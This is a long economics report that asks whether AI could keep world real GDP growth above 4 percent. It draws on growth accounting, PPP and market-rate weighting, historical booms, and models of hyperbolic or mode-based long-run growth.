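# Could AI sustain world economic growth above four percent? The conditions, the bottlenecks and the measurement

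## What growth above four percent means and where the world economy stands

World economic growth is the yearly percentage rise in what all countries together produce. Official forecasts for 2026 to 2028 put it at around 3 percent a year. Many economists and AI researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to raise that rate, but they disagree about how much. Some expect an effect too small to notice in any one year. Others discuss "explosive" growth of about 30 percent a year or more.

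Whether AI could keep world growth above 4 percent for years is a far more modest question than whether it could produce 30 percent growth. Four percent is about one percentage point above the current trend, and the world economy has grown that fast before, for example in 2007. Arguments against 30 percent growth therefore don't settle whether 4 percent is possible, and showing that it is would do little to support the higher figure.

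### Real GDP and compounding

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. The flour in a loaf of bread is not counted separately, because the value of the loaf already includes it. Real GDP is GDP with price changes removed. If the money value of output rises by 7 percent in a year while prices rise by 4 percent, real GDP has grown by about 3 percent. Statisticians remove price changes using a price index, so any error in the index, such as missing an improvement in a product's quality, also causes an error in measured growth.

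Moving from 3 percent growth to 4 percent raises the growth rate by a third. Hardly anyone would notice the difference in a single year, but it compounds. Output doubles in about 35 years at 2 percent, 23 years at 3 percent, 18 years at 4 percent and less than three years at 30 percent. After 25 years, a world growing at 4 percent would produce about 27 percent more than if it had grown at 3 percent.

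### Where growth comes from

An economy can produce more by using more labour, by using more capital (machines, buildings, software), or by getting more out of the labour and capital it already has. Economists separate these sources with the growth-accounting identity:

> output growth = TFP growth + capital share × capital growth + labour share × labour growth

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, and they add up to one. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra labour and extra capital. Because it is not measured directly, it includes any errors in the other terms as well as improvements in technology and management.

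An example with invented numbers shows how the identity works. If the capital share is one-third, a common assumption, and capital grows by 3 percent, labour by 1 percent and TFP by 0.8 percent, output grows by 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.8, or about 2.5 percent. Raising output growth to 4 percent would take either 1.5 points more TFP growth or 4.5 points more capital growth, because each point of capital growth adds only a third of a point to output growth.

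AI can affect more than one of these terms. Building data centres adds to capital straight away, while the effect on productivity depends on how people then use the machines. They can use them for automation, in which a machine takes over a task that a person did, or for augmentation, in which AI helps a person do a task better or faster. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) cites a case of augmentation in which customer-support agents in the Philippines became 15 percent more productive on average with an AI assistant. The distinction matters for the accounting because large-scale automation can move income from workers to the owners of machines, and so change the income shares that the example above held fixed.

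The same World Bank analysis estimates potential growth, the rate at which an economy can keep growing without rising inflation. Actual growth can exceed potential for a while, when idle factories reopen or governments spend heavily, but not indefinitely. The Bank's economists put global potential growth at 3.6 percent a year in the 2000s and 2.8 percent in the 2010s, and they project about 2.2 percent for the 2020s. In their figures, TFP growth falls from 1.4 to 1.1 to 0.8 percent over the same three decades, which accounts for more than 40 percent of the slowdown. Weaker investment and slower growth in the workforce account for the rest.

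The 2.2 percent figure is uncertain because potential growth is an estimate, and this one relies on projections from 2022 onward. Actual world growth was 2.8 or 2.9 percent in each year from 2023 to 2025 on the Bank's headline measure. Part of the gap may reflect recovery from the pandemic, and the projection may also have been too low. Still, the trend is downward, and a sustained rise to 4 percent would have to reverse it.

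### Two ways of adding up the world

Statisticians calculate world growth by averaging countries' growth rates, giving larger economies more weight. An economy's size depends on how they convert its output into dollars.

Market exchange-rate weights convert each country's output at the rate at which currencies actually trade. Purchasing-power-parity (PPP) weights value it at common world prices. Callen's *Purchasing Power Parity* gives the example of a hamburger that costs £2 in London and $4 in New York, which implies a PPP rate of two dollars to the pound, whatever the market rate. The two methods differ most for poorer countries, because services such as haircuts and taxi rides can't be traded across borders and are cheap where wages are low. Market exchange rates therefore value a haircut in Dhaka well below a similar one in New York.

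In a hypothetical world of two countries, the rich one produces $100 of output and grows by 2 percent. The poor one produces $50 of output at market exchange rates and grows by 7 percent. Prices in the poor country are half as high, so at common prices its output is also worth $100.

| | Growth | Output at market rates | Output at common prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 2% | $100 | $100 |
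| Poor country | 7% | $50 | $100 |
| World growth | | 3.7% | 4.5% |

The poor country counts for a third of the average with market weights and half with PPP weights, so the two economies' combined growth is below 4 percent by one method and above it by the other.

The actual gap between the two measures of world growth is somewhat smaller. For 2016, Callen gives 3.2 percent with PPP weights and 2.4 percent at market rates. China's weight that year was about 18 percent using PPP and 15 percent at market rates, while India's was 7 and 3 percent. *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's April forecast, forecasts growth of 3.1 percent for 2026 with PPP weights and 2.6 percent at market rates.

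Both methods have flaws. PPP weights better reflect the quantity of things people produce and consume, and they are fairly stable, whereas exchange-rate swings can move a market-weighted average even if no country's growth has changed. But PPP rates are hard to measure. They depend on large international surveys of about 1,000 products that take place only every few years, so statisticians have to estimate the rates between surveys.

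Those estimates can be badly wrong. In December 2007 the International Comparison Program, which runs the surveys, released new price data for 2005. China had taken part for the first time, and India for the first time since 1985. Until then the figures for China had rested on a comparison of Chinese and American prices from 1986. The new data cut the estimate of China's PPP output for 2005 by around 40 percent. China's estimated share of world output in 2007 fell from 15.8 to 10.9 percent, and India's from 6.4 to 4.6 percent. Because two of the fastest-growing economies now had less weight in the world average, the IMF lowered its estimates of world growth by about half a percentage point for each year from 2002 to 2007 (Elekdag and Lall 2008, *Global Growth Estimates Trimmed After PPP Revisions*). The estimate for 2007 fell from 5.2 to 4.7 percent.

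A half-point revision is large when the present trend is only about one point from the threshold. A downward revision of that size would move a year's growth from 4.3 percent to below 4, even though actual output had not changed.

### The four percent threshold

In this report, sustained growth above 4 percent means that world real GDP growth averages more than that over at least five years, not counting a rebound from recession. The threshold is a convention, and a decade at 3.9 percent would be nearly as remarkable as a decade at 4.1.

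The 4 percent threshold refers to total GDP, because official world forecasts report total output and power stations and factories have to keep up with it. GDP per person is a better guide to living standards, and the two can grow at very different rates. For low-income countries, the World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook* projects total growth of about 5.5 percent a year in 2027 and 2028, but growth per person of only about 2.7 percent over 2026 to 2028. Because population growth counts towards the threshold, reaching 4 percent requires faster productivity growth as population growth slows than it did in the 1960s.

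The test requires at least five years because a spending surge can lift growth for a year or two without making the economy more productive, and AI's effect on growth in 2026 comes mainly from investment. Five years should outlast many such surges and is short enough for someone to check the result. It also lets the difference build up, since five years of 4 percent growth raise output by about 22 percent, compared with 16 percent at 3 percent growth. Passing the test would not show whether AI had raised output once, with the gain phasing in over a decade (a level effect), or raised the growth rate permanently (a growth effect), because either could produce five years above 4 percent.

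A fair measure of growth starts from a normal year, not from the bottom of a slump, because part of a rebound only makes up for earlier losses. An economy that shrinks by 3 percent and then grows by 6 percent has averaged 1.4 percent a year. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) forecasts a milder rebound in the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, where growth falls to 1.6 percent in 2026 because of war in the region, then rises to 5.0 percent in 2027. Growth over the two years averages 3.3 percent, which is less than the 4.0 percent of 2025.

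This report mainly uses PPP weights because the IMF and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) both use them for their headline figures. The market-rate figure should appear alongside wherever one exists, since four percent is usually harder to reach at market rates. If world growth passed four percent with PPP weights but not at market rates, it would be coming disproportionately from poorer countries, which would be good news but might have little to do with AI.

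### The present position

No major official forecast has world economic growth reaching 4 percent in any year to 2028. The IMF's October figures are 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, after 3.5 percent in 2025 (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). The OECD's December forecast is 3.2 percent for 2026 and 3.3 percent for both 2027 and 2028 (Xinhua, 2026, *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026*). The World Bank's headline figures from June are lower in every year.

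| Forecast | Weights | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2026 (from Lawder) | PPP | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 | – |
| OECD, December 2026 (from Xinhua) | PPP | – | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| World Bank, June 2026, headline | Market | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| World Bank, June 2026, alternative | PPP | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The World Bank's 2026 growth forecast of 2.5 percent is lower than the IMF's 3.1 percent mostly because the two institutions weight countries differently. The Bank's headline figure uses market exchange rates, while the IMF's uses PPP weights. The Bank also publishes its forecasts with PPP weights, which raise the 2026 figure to 2.9 percent. For 2025, which is already over, the Bank's PPP figure and the IMF's are both 3.5 percent. The remaining 0.2-point gap for 2026 reflects timing and judgement. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), published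 in July, a month after the Bank's report, forecast 3.0 percent.

Two large shocks have pushed the growth figures for 2026 in opposite directions. War in the Middle East has slowed growth by disrupting oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Investment in AI has raised growth in the countries that build AI systems and especially in those that supply the hardware, such as South Korea and Malaysia. World GDP captures the effect of this investment better than American GDP does, because US firms import much of their equipment, and imports count towards the GDP of the country that made them.

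World growth would be unlikely to reach 4 percent in 2026 even without the war. In April the IMF calculated that, without the war, it would have forecast 3.4 percent for the year. AI investment has turned out stronger since then, so the true figure may be a little higher. *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%* (耿 and 刘, 2026) reports an IMF estimate that the Hormuz disruption could take 0.9 points off world growth in 2026. Adding this to the IMF's 3.1 percent forecast gives 4 percent, but the 0.9 is a gross figure that does not allow for rerouted exports, extra production elsewhere and the release of oil reserves.

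Growth rates also differ widely around the world average. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026) gives the IMF's 2027 forecast as 1.8 percent for advanced economies and 4.4 percent for emerging and developing ones. For these to average 3.4 percent, the emerging and developing group must have a weight of about 60 percent. The World Bank's headline figures imply a weight of only a little over 40 percent for that group.

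If AI raised growth only in the advanced economies, and the emerging economies grew as forecast for 2027, the advanced economies would have to grow by about 3.4 percent a year for world growth to reach 4 percent on the IMF's PPP weights, or 3.9 percent on the World Bank's market weights. Either way, their growth would have to roughly double. If the whole rise came from the emerging economies instead, they would have to grow by about 5.4 percent on PPP weights or about 7 percent on market weights.

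## When the world economy has grown faster than four percent

Measured with PPP weights, the world economy grew by more than 4 percent in 11 of the 46 years from 1980 to 2025. Five of those years came in a row, from 2003 to 2007, and most of the others followed a recession. A much longer run of fast growth began after the Second World War and ended around the oil crisis of 1973.

| Period | Average growth, PPP weights | Average growth, market weights | Sustained growth above 4 percent? |
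|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–73 | 4.9 | – | Yes |
| 1984–88 | 4.1 | 3.9 | Doubtful, since 1984 was partly a rebound |
| 2003–07 | 5.1 | 3.6 | Yes with PPP weights, not quite at market rates |
| 2010–11 | 4.8 | – | No, a rebound |
| 2021 | 6.7 | 6.5 | No, a rebound |

The first row uses estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, on which most long-run comparisons rely. The PPP figures for 1984 to 2011 are averages from DBnomics' *World*, an archived copy of the IMF's annual series as of April 2020. The market-rate figures for the 1980s and 2000s are from a DBnomics copy from 2010, and those for 2021 are from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

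### Applying the five-year test

Measured with PPP weights, world growth in the boom of 2003 to 2007 was above four percent whichever edition of the data one uses. In January 2008, just after the new price survey had cut China's and India's weights, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2008) gave world growth as 4.4, 5.0 and 4.9 percent for 2005, 2006 and 2007. By April 2020 the IMF had raised those figures to 4.9, 5.5 and 5.6. The market-rate average of 3.6 percent does not include a decade of later revisions, so the true figure may be closer to 4.

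A five-year growth average can depend heavily on its starting year. With PPP weights, growth averaged 4.1 percent from 2021 to 2025, but this followed a 2.7 percent contraction of the world economy in 2020. Between 2019 and 2025, it grew by only about 2.9 percent a year. Growth also averaged 4.1 percent from 2010 to 2014, because output grew by 5.4 percent in 2010 after falling slightly in 2009.

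World economic growth averaged more than 4 percent in six of the 36 overlapping five-year periods between 1980 and 2019. Four of the six include most of the 2003–07 boom, and the other two are 1984–88 and 2010–14. This makes the 2003–07 boom the only clear case of sustained growth above 4 percent since 1980.

No calendar decade since then has reached 4 percent either. Growth averaged 3.1 percent in both the 1980s and the 1990s, 3.9 percent in the 2000s and 3.8 percent in the 2010s. *Will the 2010s be viewed as a period of global growth*, from the British research institute NIESR, notes that the 2000s and 2010s look alike only because of the financial crisis. Excluding the recession and the recovery from it, NIESR puts growth at about 4.5 percent in most of the 2000s and 3.5 percent in most of the 2010s. The World Bank repeated in June that the 2020s are on track to be the weakest decade since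 the 1960s (Lichtenberg 2026).

The postwar boom lasted far longer than five years, but its speed is in dispute. Guthmann (2025), in *On the measurement of growth over the long run*, argues that Maddison's data overstate growth after 1950 relative to growth before it. Modern official statistics tend to show faster growth than historians' reconstructions. For the United States between 1929 and 1957, for example, the official accounts give 3.6 percent a year and a historical reconstruction gives just under 3. Guthmann scales the official figures down using the years that both kinds of series cover. By the adjusted figures, world income per person grew by about 2.5 percent a year from 1950 to 1970. World population grew by almost 2 percent a year, so total growth was around 4.5 percent a year, still above the four percent threshold.

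Guthmann also gives a reason not to treat 4 percent as a sharp line, which is that measured growth depends on the statistical method. In a hypothetical economy that produces only food and manufactures, growth is 3.9 percent a year under the method most developing countries use, which values output at the prices of a few fixed base years. It is 4.1 percent if statisticians update the prices they use every year, and 4.5 percent if they also adjust for improving quality, as American statisticians do.

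### Catch-up growth and frontier growth

Part of the postwar boom was recovery from the war. By Guthmann's figures, income per person in 1950 was still 27 percent below its 1938 level in Germany and 19 percent below it in Japan. Getting back to that level accounts for about a third of Germany's growth over the next twenty years, but only about an eighth of Japan's. By 1970, income per person in Japan was four times its prewar level.

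Most of Japan's growth was catch-up. A country that is behind the technological leader can grow quickly by adopting machines, methods and forms of organisation that already exist elsewhere. Japanese and European firms did this with American technology, and falling trade barriers gave them larger markets. Growth is harder for the leader because somebody has to invent the technology first. Catch-up tends to slow as there is less left to copy.

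Guthmann's estimates of income per person, given here as a percentage of the American level, show the pattern. The figures for India include Pakistan and Bangladesh.

| | 1950 | 1970 | 1990 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 17 | 60 | 83 | 72 |
| China | 5 | 5 | 8 | 27 |
| India | 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Japanese income per person grew by 8.4 percent a year from 1950 to 1970, 3.4 percent from 1970 to 1990 and 0.5 percent from 1990 to 2020. Catch-up growth doesn't always fade so quickly. Our World in Data's *Which countries achieved economic growth?* reports that income per person in Taiwan rose from $1,400 in 1950 to $42,300 in 2016, which works out at about 5.3 percent a year.

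China, the largest of the countries catching up, grew by 10 to 11 percent a year in the mid-2000s. In 2007 it made up about 11 percent of world output by the weights used at the time, so it contributed about 1.2 percentage points of the world's 4.9 percent growth. India also contributed, and the boom extended well beyond these two countries. In a 2007 chapter on the global business cycle, the IMF found that two-thirds of all countries had averaged more than 4 percent growth from 2003 to 2006.

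The same chapter attributed the length and steadiness of recent expansions largely to better monetary policy and stronger institutions, and predicted that those causes would persist. Two years later the world was in recession, but growth from 2003 to 2009 still averaged 4.1 percent with PPP weights because China and India kept growing through the crisis. At market exchange rates, the average was far below 4 percent.

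### The two percent trend in the United States

The United States has been at or near the technological frontier since the late nineteenth century, so its history is the best available guide to how fast the frontier moves. American income per person has grown by a little under 2 percent a year for about 150 years according to Maddison's figures, or 1.6 percent according to Guthmann's.

The rate was also steady until 1990. In Guthmann's figures, it was 1.8 percent a year from 1870 to 1929, then 1.7 percent from 1929 to 1970 and again from 1970 to 1990. It fell to 1.0 percent from 1990 to 2020, a period that ends in the pandemic. Americans adopted electricity, cars, telephones, computers and the internet over those 150 years, but none of them visibly raised the country's long-run growth rate.

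One possible explanation is that the effects were real but temporary. The World Bank cites estimates that electrification added about 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth in Europe, and that information and communications technology added about 0.5 points in the United States, each for about 12 years. An extra half point a year for 12 years leaves output about 6 percent higher, which is a large gain but barely visible in a trend that has multiplied incomes more than tenfold.

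Another explanation is that each new technology kept growth from slowing as the gains from older ones ran out. Nobody can observe how fast the American economy would have grown without computers, so we can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right.

If the trend of nearly 2 percent has always depended on some major new technology arriving, AI may simply be the technology that keeps the trend going for the next few decades. In that case, a forecast that added the whole effect of AI to the old trend would count part of the gain twice.

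### Which of the past causes remain

Of the past causes of fast world growth, the increase in the working-age population has faded most clearly. The IMF's 2007 chapter put world growth since 2004 at 4.9 percent a year, but only 3.2 percent after adjusting for that increase, which therefore accounted for about 1.7 percentage points. The adjusted rate was only slightly lower than that of the 1960s.

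Population growth now contributes much less. The UN estimates that world population growth has fallen from about 2 percent a year in the 1960s to a little under 1 percent. In the IMF's April 2026 forecasts for 2031, total output grows faster than output per person by 1.1 percentage points in emerging and developing economies and by 0.2 points in advanced ones. Together, these gaps imply that population growth will add 0.7 or 0.8 points to world growth. Because the world is ageing, the working-age population is unlikely to grow much faster than the population as a whole. Adding 0.8 points to the 3.2 percent of the mid-2000s gives 4.0 percent, so even a repeat of that boom would only just reach the threshold.

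Some regions still have fast-growing workforces. The World Bank (2026) expects 1.2 billion young people in developing economies to reach working age over the next decade. That is the number before subtracting people who will retire, and not all of the newcomers will find productive work. Income per person in these economies is also only about 12 percent of the level in advanced economies, so each new worker adds much less to world output than a new worker in a rich country.

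China's contribution is shrinking too, although its economy is now much larger. The IMF expects Chinese growth to slow to 3.3 percent by 2031. At China's 2016 share of world output, around 18 percent at PPP, growth at that rate would add about 0.6 percentage points to world growth, half of what China added in 2007. India's forecast growth of 6.5 percent would add around half a point at its 2016 share of 7 percent, and somewhat more as its share rises.

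Poorer countries still have plenty of room to catch up. China's income per person in 2020 was a smaller fraction of the American level than Japan's had been in 1970, and India's was smaller still. Fast growth can also last, as it has in Asia. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how global GDP has changed over the past 40 years* reports average growth of more than 5 percent in South Asia and 4.9 percent in East Asia and the Pacific over four decades. But countries with room to catch up do not always do so. India's income per person was lower relative to America's in 1990 than it had been in 1950, and Africa's growth has averaged above 4 percent in only one decade since the 1980s, from 2002 to 2011.

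The outlook for trade is less clear. The World Bank's *Foreword* (2025) warned that trade disputes had upended many of the policies that helped spread prosperity after the Second World War, and forecast world growth of only 2.3 percent for 2025. Growth was 2.9 percent at market exchange rates, partly because companies shipped goods ahead of policy changes and quickly rearranged their supply chains. Still, adapting well to new trade barriers is unlikely to raise growth as much as removing old ones did, or as much as China's entry into world markets did.

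Growth above 4 percent therefore has precedents, but their causes are weaker now, and AI would have to make up the difference. It could speed up growth in the advanced economies or help poorer ones catch up, and the historical record is more encouraging for catch-up. If the advanced economies supplied the whole increase, they would have to grow by 3.4 percent a year. Because their populations are barely growing, that means more than 3 percent per person, nearly twice the long-run American rate. Their combined output grew by only 3.0 percent in 2006, one of the best years of the last boom.

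For the emerging economies, the equivalent figure of 5.4 percent would not be unusual, since they averaged 5.0 percent from 2008 to 2017 and more than 7 percent in the mid-2000s. But they would have to reach it while their workforces and China's economy grow more slowly than before. AI would have to help people in poorer countries adopt existing technology faster than they do now, which is a different task from developing new technology in the countries at the frontier.

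## What the long history of accelerating growth does and does not predict

The steady American trend of a little under 2 percent a year covers only about 150 years, and over thousands of years growth has sped up. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that in one reconstruction world output first grew by more than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, by more than 0.3 percent around 1400 and by more than 3 percent shortly after 1900. The second tenfold increase took far less time than the first, and a third would bring growth to 30 percent.

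Some economists see this history as a few long eras of steady growth separated by jumps. Others see one continuous acceleration, in which the economy grows faster as a result of getting bigger. If either pattern continued, growth would eventually far exceed 4 percent.

### History as a series of jumps

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits the jumps to estimates of world output going back two million years. Within each "mode", output doubles at regular intervals. The figures below are from the version preferred by Hanson, an economist at George Mason University.

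| Mode | Output doubles every | Growth per year | Faster than the previous mode by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | about 140 times |

A new mode of growth begins in a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest. It barely affects the total until it is large, and then the whole economy speeds up to match it. Farming populations, for example, seem to have grown for several thousand years before they outnumbered hunters.

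If the next mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the world economy would double every one to three weeks. Hanson's dates for its arrival depend on how one measures the length of a mode. By one measure it should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, and by another it is due around 2070. Hanson writes in the abstract only that the history "weakly suggests" such a change.

The estimate of one to three weeks is less certain than its narrow range suggests, because it comes from only three ratios. One of them compares hunting with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, which isn't an economic quantity. The other two transitions are too few to show how much the size of a jump varies.

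The model has also done badly since Hanson published it. It predicted that the industrial mode would draw level with the older one in 2020, when world growth would be halfway between the two modes' rates, or about 5.5 percent a year. Actual growth has been nearer 3 percent. An earlier test also suggested that the model's timing was unreliable. Using only data up to 1900, the preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but it grew 37-fold.

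### History as continuous acceleration

The case for continuous acceleration starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. Each factory needs its own machine, but many factories can use the same design. A larger population has more inventors, and everyone benefits from what each inventor comes up with.

The economist Michael Kremer turned this into a model of world population in 1993. Suppose each person has a fixed chance of making a discovery, so that technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. Suppose also that people are poor enough for any extra food to support extra children, which keeps income per person near subsistence. Population and output then rise together with technology, and the growth rate of output is proportional to output itself. If Y is output and a is a constant, the growth rate is aY, and the amount added each year is the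 growth rate times output:

> dY/dt = aY × Y = aY²

With ordinary exponential growth, the amount added is proportional to Y and the growth rate never changes. Here it is proportional to Y², and the solution, starting from output Y₀, is:

> Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t)

The denominator reaches zero, and output becomes infinite, when t = 1/(aY₀). Since aY₀ is the starting growth rate, an economy that begins at 3 percent reaches that point in 1/0.03, or about 33, years. The first doubling takes about 17 years, the second about 8 and the third about 4, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 33 years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

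Output can reach infinity in finite time even if the growth rate rises less than proportionally with output. In the more general equation, the growth rate is proportional to Y raised to a power B. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but if B is even slightly above zero, output still reaches infinity in finite time, though later than if B were one.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) estimated B from world output since 10,000 BC, using a model that allows for random shocks such as plagues and wars. The estimate was 0.55, so each doubling of output raised the growth rate by a little under half. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047.

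*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a plainer account of the same work, gives an example of how growth accelerates. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from two to six. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36 units.

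Infinite output is impossible, so Roodman takes the model's prediction of it as a sign that the model leaves out something that would matter at very high growth rates, such as the time people need to adopt inventions or the limits of natural resources. When he added resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed. He concludes more broadly that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

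The predicted dates have a poor record too. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead fallen by half since the late 1960s. The best hyperbolic curve in Hanson's paper reached infinity in 2004. In *Historical economic growth trends*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports that a curve fitted to the years 1300 to 1950 reached infinity in the late twentieth century. Roodman's model gives 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019.

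### Why growth stopped accelerating

The predicted date of infinite output keeps moving later because growth has stopped speeding up. Roodman's model predicts too much growth for every decade from 1960 on. If the world economy were following a curve with his exponent that reaches infinity in 2047, it would have grown by more than 6 percent in 2019, about twice the actual rate.

Davidson's explanation is that extra output now makes people richer and better educated but no longer increases the population. From about 1880, people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they became richer, and other countries later followed. Roodman notes that the worldwide average fell from 5.0 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Machines and technology still grow with output, but Davidson judges that those two alone are not enough to keep growth accelerating, because new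 ideas become harder to find.

The timing fits fairly well, since world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and the postwar boom ended a few years later. But falling fertility is not the only possible cause. Ideas may have become so much harder to find in the twentieth century that growth would have levelled off even if families had stayed large. Davidson found that in several standard models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had still risen with output. He thinks fertility is the more likely explanation but remains uncertain. AI Impacts also leaves open whether the size of the population or the size of the economy drove the earlier acceleration.

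American history doesn't fit neatly either. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. One possible reason is that a growing share of people went into research, which would have offset slower population growth for a while. Roodman thinks economists explain the long acceleration more easily than the steady growth that followed it.

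### How AI could restart the loop

If the loop broke because output stopped producing more workers, machines that do the same work could repair it. A company can't use its profits to create more adults, but it can use them to build more computers. Davidson sets out the three situations roughly like this:

> Before about 1880: more ideas → more output → more people → more ideas
>
> Since then: more ideas → more output → richer people, but not more of them
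>
> With AI that can replace workers: more ideas → more output → more AI systems → more ideas

Davidson illustrates the last case with robots that can do any job a person can do, for less money. The labour force then includes robots, so it grows whenever someone invests in more of them. Because labour once again increases with output, the equations behind the old acceleration apply again. Growth may even accelerate faster than before, since factories can make robots faster than families can raise children.

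In this argument, growth accelerated under a certain condition that later ended, and AI could bring that condition back. The argument does not assume that the past trend will continue, but it does depend on how much of people's work AI can take over. In the models Davidson reviews, growth would rise only temporarily if AI automated a fixed set of tasks and then stopped. Lasting acceleration would need fast automation across most of the economy, including research and the work of putting new technology to use.

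In 2021 Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10 percent. That combined a chance of more than 30 percent that people would develop AI advanced enough to do this in time with a chance of more than one in three that it would then cause explosive growth. The 30 percent estimate predates today's AI systems and probably looks low now. The one-in-three estimate depends more on economics than on AI, so better AI systems change it less.

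### How far the old data can be trusted

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so the estimates for most of history are guesses about population multiplied by an assumed income per person. Roodman's series starts with 4 million people in 10,000 BC living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars. To judge the errors, he uses a database that gives population estimates a margin of 100 percent for 10,000 BC, 75 percent for the year 1 and 25 percent for 1700.

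The historian Sean Manning argues in *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* that the data needed to calculate world GDP per person in the ancient world do not exist, and that it would be the wrong measure even if they did. Averages over continents and millennia hide the rise and fall of particular countries, which people at the time could see.

Roodman tested whether errors in the old data could change his results. Lowering all the estimates, with the oldest lowered most, moved the median date from 2047 to 2050, and raising them in the same way moved it to 2043. The date is therefore not very sensitive to errors that all go in one direction. But the test does not show whether growth before 1500 rose smoothly or in jumps, because that depends on errors that differ from one century to the next.

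In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also examined several other kinds of evidence, including archaeological population estimates based on radiocarbon dates. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and a one-off change fits the data at least as well.

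In one calculation, Garfinkel used population figures up to 1700 to estimate the exponent B at between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range is too wide to settle whether growth was accelerating, because it includes zero, which would mean no acceleration, and its upper end is close to Roodman's 0.55.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to use. A 50 percent error in the population estimate for year 1 would be enough to remove the apparent speed-up after it. But he did not think this favoured the view that growth sped up in jumps. A model with three separate eras has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Growth also rose gradually after 1500, the period with the best data.

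Garfinkel answered that a slow, one-off transition would also produce a gradual rise after 1500. The period was also unusual because potatoes and maize from the Americas allowed populations elsewhere to grow. He also thinks that hunting, farming and industrial societies differ so much that one equation is unlikely to describe all of them.

Some evidence for Kremer's mechanism doesn't depend on estimates of ancient growth rates. Kremer compared five regions that had little contact with one another for thousands of years. Ranking them by population in 10,000 BC gives the same order as ranking them by technology in 1500. The chance of a perfect match between two random rankings of five regions is 1 in 120. But something else could have caused the match. Davidson mentions, for example, that Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia did.

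Roodman's results also give some support to jumps. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated histories, and the model underpredicted again for 1870 and 1913. A theory of smooth acceleration that underpredicts the nineteenth century and overpredicts the period since 1960 is missing something important. I don't think the evidence rules out either view, since more people probably did mean more ideas, and something else probably also changed around the Industrial Revolution.

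The choice between the two matters less for forecasting than it might seem. Karnofsky writes in *A note on historical economic growth* that Hanson's jumps and Roodman's curve both point to a dramatic speed-up this century if their patterns continue. He accepts that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern, and that his own case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker without continuous acceleration. Garfinkel thinks the Industrial Revolution may have been a single event with particular causes, in which case there may be no pattern to continue.

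### Whether a century of steady growth rules out another change

Davidson argues that 120 years of steady growth are weak evidence that the modern trend will last. Someone in 1400 or 1900 who ruled out growth rates higher than any yet seen would have been wrong. If we don't know why growth rose in the past, he argues, we shouldn't be confident that it won't rise again. He gives more weight to the recent trend when forecasting the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more weight to the longer history when forecasting later in the century.

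In Roodman's data, world output doubled about nine times between 10,000 BC and 1820, and between six and seven times from 1820 to 2019. If growth depends on the size of the economy, doublings are a better measure than years of its chances to accelerate, and a large share of those chances came in the modern period. The lack of acceleration in recent decades is therefore fairly strong evidence that growth no longer speeds up just because the economy gets larger. It is much weaker evidence about an economy in which machines can replace workers, because no such economy has existed yet.

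Fisher and Severini (2025), political scientists at Georgetown University, criticise predicting technology from long historical curves in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that people disagree less about AI itself than in their assumptions about history. Anyone who extends a curve assumes that the process behind it will stay the same. In 1909, for example, the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal mining, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

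Fisher and Severini find the same fault in forecasts that growth must level off. The forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a flattening curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at about 72 percent. In the United States it is now around 92 percent. Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures. Growth stagnates if new obstacles to progress multiply faster than innovations, stays steady if they multiply at the same pace, and runs away if they multiply more slowly. Fisher and Severini do not think we can predict from past curves which to expect.

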